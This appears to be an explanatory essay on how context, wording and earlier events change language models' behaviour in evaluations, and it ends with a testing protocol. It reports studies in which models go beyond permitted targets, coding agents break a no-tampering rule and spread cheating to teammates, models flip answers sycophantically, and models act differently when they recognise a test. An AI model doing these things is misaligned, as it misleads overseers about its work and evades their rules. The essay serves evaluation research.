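A *behavioural evaluation* tests what a model does in a staged task. The task might be to repair a program under a rule against tampering with the tests, and the score is the share of runs in which the model breaks the rule. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes an evaluation that sets a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

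Behavioural tests avoid some problems of questionnaires. A habit of agreeing with statements can't inflate the score. Researchers also don't have to assume that a model's survey choices predict how it behaves, an assumption that Zhou and Ackerman's incentive experiment did little to support. But a staged task is still presented as text, and its wording, sequence of events and setting can each change what the model does.

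### Decisions and self-reports under rewording

Decisions seem steadier than self-reports when only the wording changes. Huang and colleagues compared the PVQ-40 questionnaire with advice scenarios from Reddit. They used five versions of each prompt and measured how much the score for each value varied between them, as a percentage of its average. The variation was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios. For a value with an average rating of 4, 9.3% is about 0.4 points on the six-point scale. For a value favoured in 10% of choices, 2.5% is a quarter of a percentage point.

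Part of the difference may come from the number of questions. The questionnaire has about four statements for each value, while most models' scenario scores combine 15,000 choices, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The 2.5% therefore doesn't show how often rewording changed an individual decision, which is what matters to the person asking for advice. People's individual choices can be unstable too. When a scenario was repeated with its options in a new order, the human participants chose the same option 69.4% of the time.

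Picking one of four replies also differs from most real use, where the model writes the reply itself. Rakshit and colleagues compared the values that four models said they would encourage in a situation with the values in the advice they wrote. A separate detector, built from two GPT models, identified the values in the advice. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for random answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the advice lowered the match in three of the four models. The detector did not always agree with human readers, which would lower the score even of a model whose advice matched its stated values exactly. Still, the scores are low enough that researchers who want to know what advice a model gives should examine the advice itself, not just the values the model states.

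### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Huang and colleagues reworded their instructions but kept the situations the same, whereas Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the situation in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to choose one country from each pair, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Four of the six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, about democracy and life expectancy. The models could reason before choosing, and each pair appeared in both orders.

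Trhlik and colleagues also reworded the prompts for one model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how often a country's rank among the 15 countries changed significantly between two settings, or between two wordings of the same setting.

| Questions | New setting | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 35.6% | 8.9% |
| Matters of taste | 45.0% | 11.7% |
| Factual | 16.7% | 3.3% |

A new setting changed countries' ranks four times as often as a new wording did. Both kinds of shift were modest, averaging 0.36 places for a new wording and roughly one place for a new setting. The rewording was mild (the model was "composing" a Reddit post, for example), so a freer paraphrase might have had more effect.

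The other four models were sensitive to the setting too. For each question, Trhlik and colleagues compared the choices between each pair of settings. They found significant differences in 15 of 60 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, the least sensitive model, and 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive. All five models leaned further towards countries of the Global North when they answered the bare question, and further towards the Global South when they wrote a vlog script, so leaving the setting out doesn't produce an average of the other settings.

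Trhlik and colleagues then used 50 outcomes to repeat part of *Utility Engineering*, the study that fitted one scale of utilities to many choices. The overall rankings barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the trade-offs changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in the setting where it was highest as in the setting where it was lowest. Sampling noise accounts for some of this difference, because the highest of five estimates would exceed the lowest even if the setting had no effect.

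Context changed some rankings that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death, for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other settings. A safety claim based on these rankings would therefore depend on what kind of text the model was writing.

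It is sometimes reasonable for a model to change its answer with the context. A vlog script is written in the user's voice, so the model may be guessing what this user would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such guesses from changes in the model's own preferences. But guessing the user's taste can't justify a different answer about life expectancy, which doesn't depend on the kind of text being written.

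### Earlier events act like earlier questions

In a task with several steps, earlier events can affect later behaviour just as earlier questions affect later answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to write ABORT and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

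Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, though. An agent saw a cheat only if a teammate had already cheated on the same problem, so part of the gap may come from problems that make cheating easy. Vaid avoided this in later experiments by placing cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

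| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is still very large in this fairer comparison. But with no cheat in view, Luna cheated in 44% of runs here and in only 7% when it worked alone in the first experiment. Most of that difference probably comes from one added sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without any example, compared with 4 of 68 when the sentence was absent and the team record was empty. Even the baseline in a behavioural evaluation can therefore depend on a detail that looks like background information.

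Carry-over was much stronger within one conversation than through notes passed to a fresh agent. After seeing an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The continuing conversation usually contained the agent's own cheat as well as the teammate's, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

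Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance may work as permission, and that the cheat itself shows the agent how to pass a test that every correct program fails. The results fit both explanations, since the label changed the cheating rate but some agents still cheated after seeing a rejected cheat.

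Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. A researcher who tested agents only by themselves would see a small difference between the cheating rates of Claude (0%) and Luna (7%) and miss the larger difference that appears once a teammate has cheated.

These rates aren't estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The cheating also didn't always persist. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

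### When a user disagrees

A user's objection is also an earlier event, and researchers use it to measure *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The usual score is the flip rate, the share of answers that the model changes after the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined this score with eleven models and about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contains a question, an answer and one line from the user. A control conversation is identical except that it leaves out the line:

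effect = flip rate with the user's line − flip rate without it.

On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to about 26% of its answers when the user simply asked again. Without this control, a model whose answers vary anyway would look sycophantic.

Huang and Zhang compared two kinds of objection on 240 moral questions. The user either asserted the opposite verdict or challenged the answer without giving a verdict. GPT-5-mini's flip rate rose by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 5 after a mild challenge. Haiku's rose by 13 and 22 points, respectively. Across ten models, rankings based on the two kinds of objection had an average correlation of −0.01, so "most sycophantic model" means little unless the researcher specifies the kind of objection. The rankings also differed in a check with paraphrased objections and 80 new questions.

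How the researcher asks for the final answer also matters. Huang and Zhang asked yes/no questions in both answer orders and with opposite wordings, either whether an action was wrong or whether it was acceptable. Objections made the models lean towards the word "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and objection, and towards "yes" in nine. Depending on the question's wording, a lean towards "no" can look like the model accepting the objection or keeping its original view.

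This lean can also make the two kinds of objection seem more alike. The correlation between their rankings was 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used the wording in which giving in requires a "yes", where the lean can't inflate how often models give in. It rose to 0.65 when they averaged over both wordings.

Some flips are improvements, but a plain flip rate counts them all as sycophancy. On arithmetic problems, a fairly confident contradiction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, and most of its flips came after it had visibly recalculated. Haiku abandoned right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones.

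### Signs of being tested

A test may contain clues that it is a test, such as an artificial-looking task or an obvious temptation. These clues are part of the context, and if they change what the model does and ordinary tasks lack them, the test score will be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, uses the term *verbalized metagaming* for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

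Let *r* be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test. The overall rate of rule-breaking is then

*r* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the runs that it recognises as tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 90% of the evaluation runs as tests, the measured violation rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it breaks the rule in about 9.6% of real tasks, five times the measured rate.

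Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test wouldn't fix this, because a model can respond to a clue without writing about it. The remaining runs may also involve different tasks from the dropped ones. A better experiment keeps the task the same and adds or removes one clue, as Huang and Zhang do with one line from the user.

OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. If 100 independent runs of one task produce no failures, the true failure rate for that task could still be as high as about 3%. More runs without a failure would lower that limit, but only for that task. According to the same card, OpenAI also forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This brings the test closer to one kind of real use.

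### How many contexts are enough?

Suppose two models' average scores differ by 5 points, and each model's score varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 8 points. If researchers draw *n* contexts independently for each model, the standard error of the difference is

√(8²/*n* + 8²/*n*) = 8 × √(2/*n*).

The 5-point difference equals two standard errors when

*n* = 2 × (2 × 8 / 5)² = 20.5,

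so each model needs about 21 contexts. Even then, a study would detect a real difference of this size only about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the observed gap below two standard errors as above. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 41 contexts per model.

Repeating one prompt reduces only the chance variation within that context. Even with a thousand runs, if each model is tested in only one context, the standard error of the difference between the models is at least 8 × √2, or 11.3 points. The calculation above treats the variation within a context as negligible, but with 100 runs per context and a rate near 50%, it has a standard deviation of 5 points, which raises the number of contexts needed from 21 to 29.

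Testing both models in the same contexts can reduce the number. If *ρ* is the correlation between their scores across contexts, the requirement becomes

*n* = 20.5 × (1 − *ρ*).

If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across contexts, 11 shared contexts are enough. Sharing contexts does not reduce the number needed if the contexts that raise one model's score don't affect the other's, as happened with Luna and Claude when the context included an accepted cheat.

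The contexts also have to differ in the ways that real tasks differ. Twenty-one paraphrases of one story may show a lot about the effect of wording, but they cover only one situation.

### When the context should change the behaviour

Users need a model to respond to some differences in context, and averaging its behaviour across those contexts would make a good model look erratic. Suppose an assistant always gives a patient's test results to the patient's doctor and never gives them to a stranger. Averaged over the two contexts, it shares them 50% of the time, the same as an assistant that decides at random.

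Researchers should therefore decide before the test which features of the context ought to change the model's behaviour, and score the model on whether it responds to them. In Vaid's experiments, the rule against cheating applied whatever a teammate had done, so the teammate's cheating should have made no difference. The faulty test, however, was a good reason to stop and report the fault. In a sycophancy test, the model should change its answer in response to a sound correction but not to mere insistence. The test needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

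### A short protocol

The following steps apply to value questions and, with small changes, to staged tasks.

1. Run each item in a fresh conversation and again after other items. The difference shows how much earlier questions or events carry over.
2. Use both orders of the options and report the results separately, because an average can hide a position bias.
3. Reword each item, and also reverse it so that the same position requires the opposite answer. Rewording shows how much the result depends on phrasing, while reversal separates the model's position from a preference for a word such as "no".
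4. Offer a neutral option, such as "it depends" or permission to stop and report a problem. Otherwise a forced pick can pass for a preference, and an agent may have no acceptable way to finish.
5. Check for saturation. If nearly every result is 0% or 100%, add closer cases, because a change in context can push a model towards a different decision without changing the score.
6. Sample contexts from the intended use, including what other users or agents may already have done. A score is a guide only to situations like those in the sample.
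7. Report the range across contexts as well as the average. An average failure rate of 5% can mean 5% in every context, or 100% in one context out of 20.
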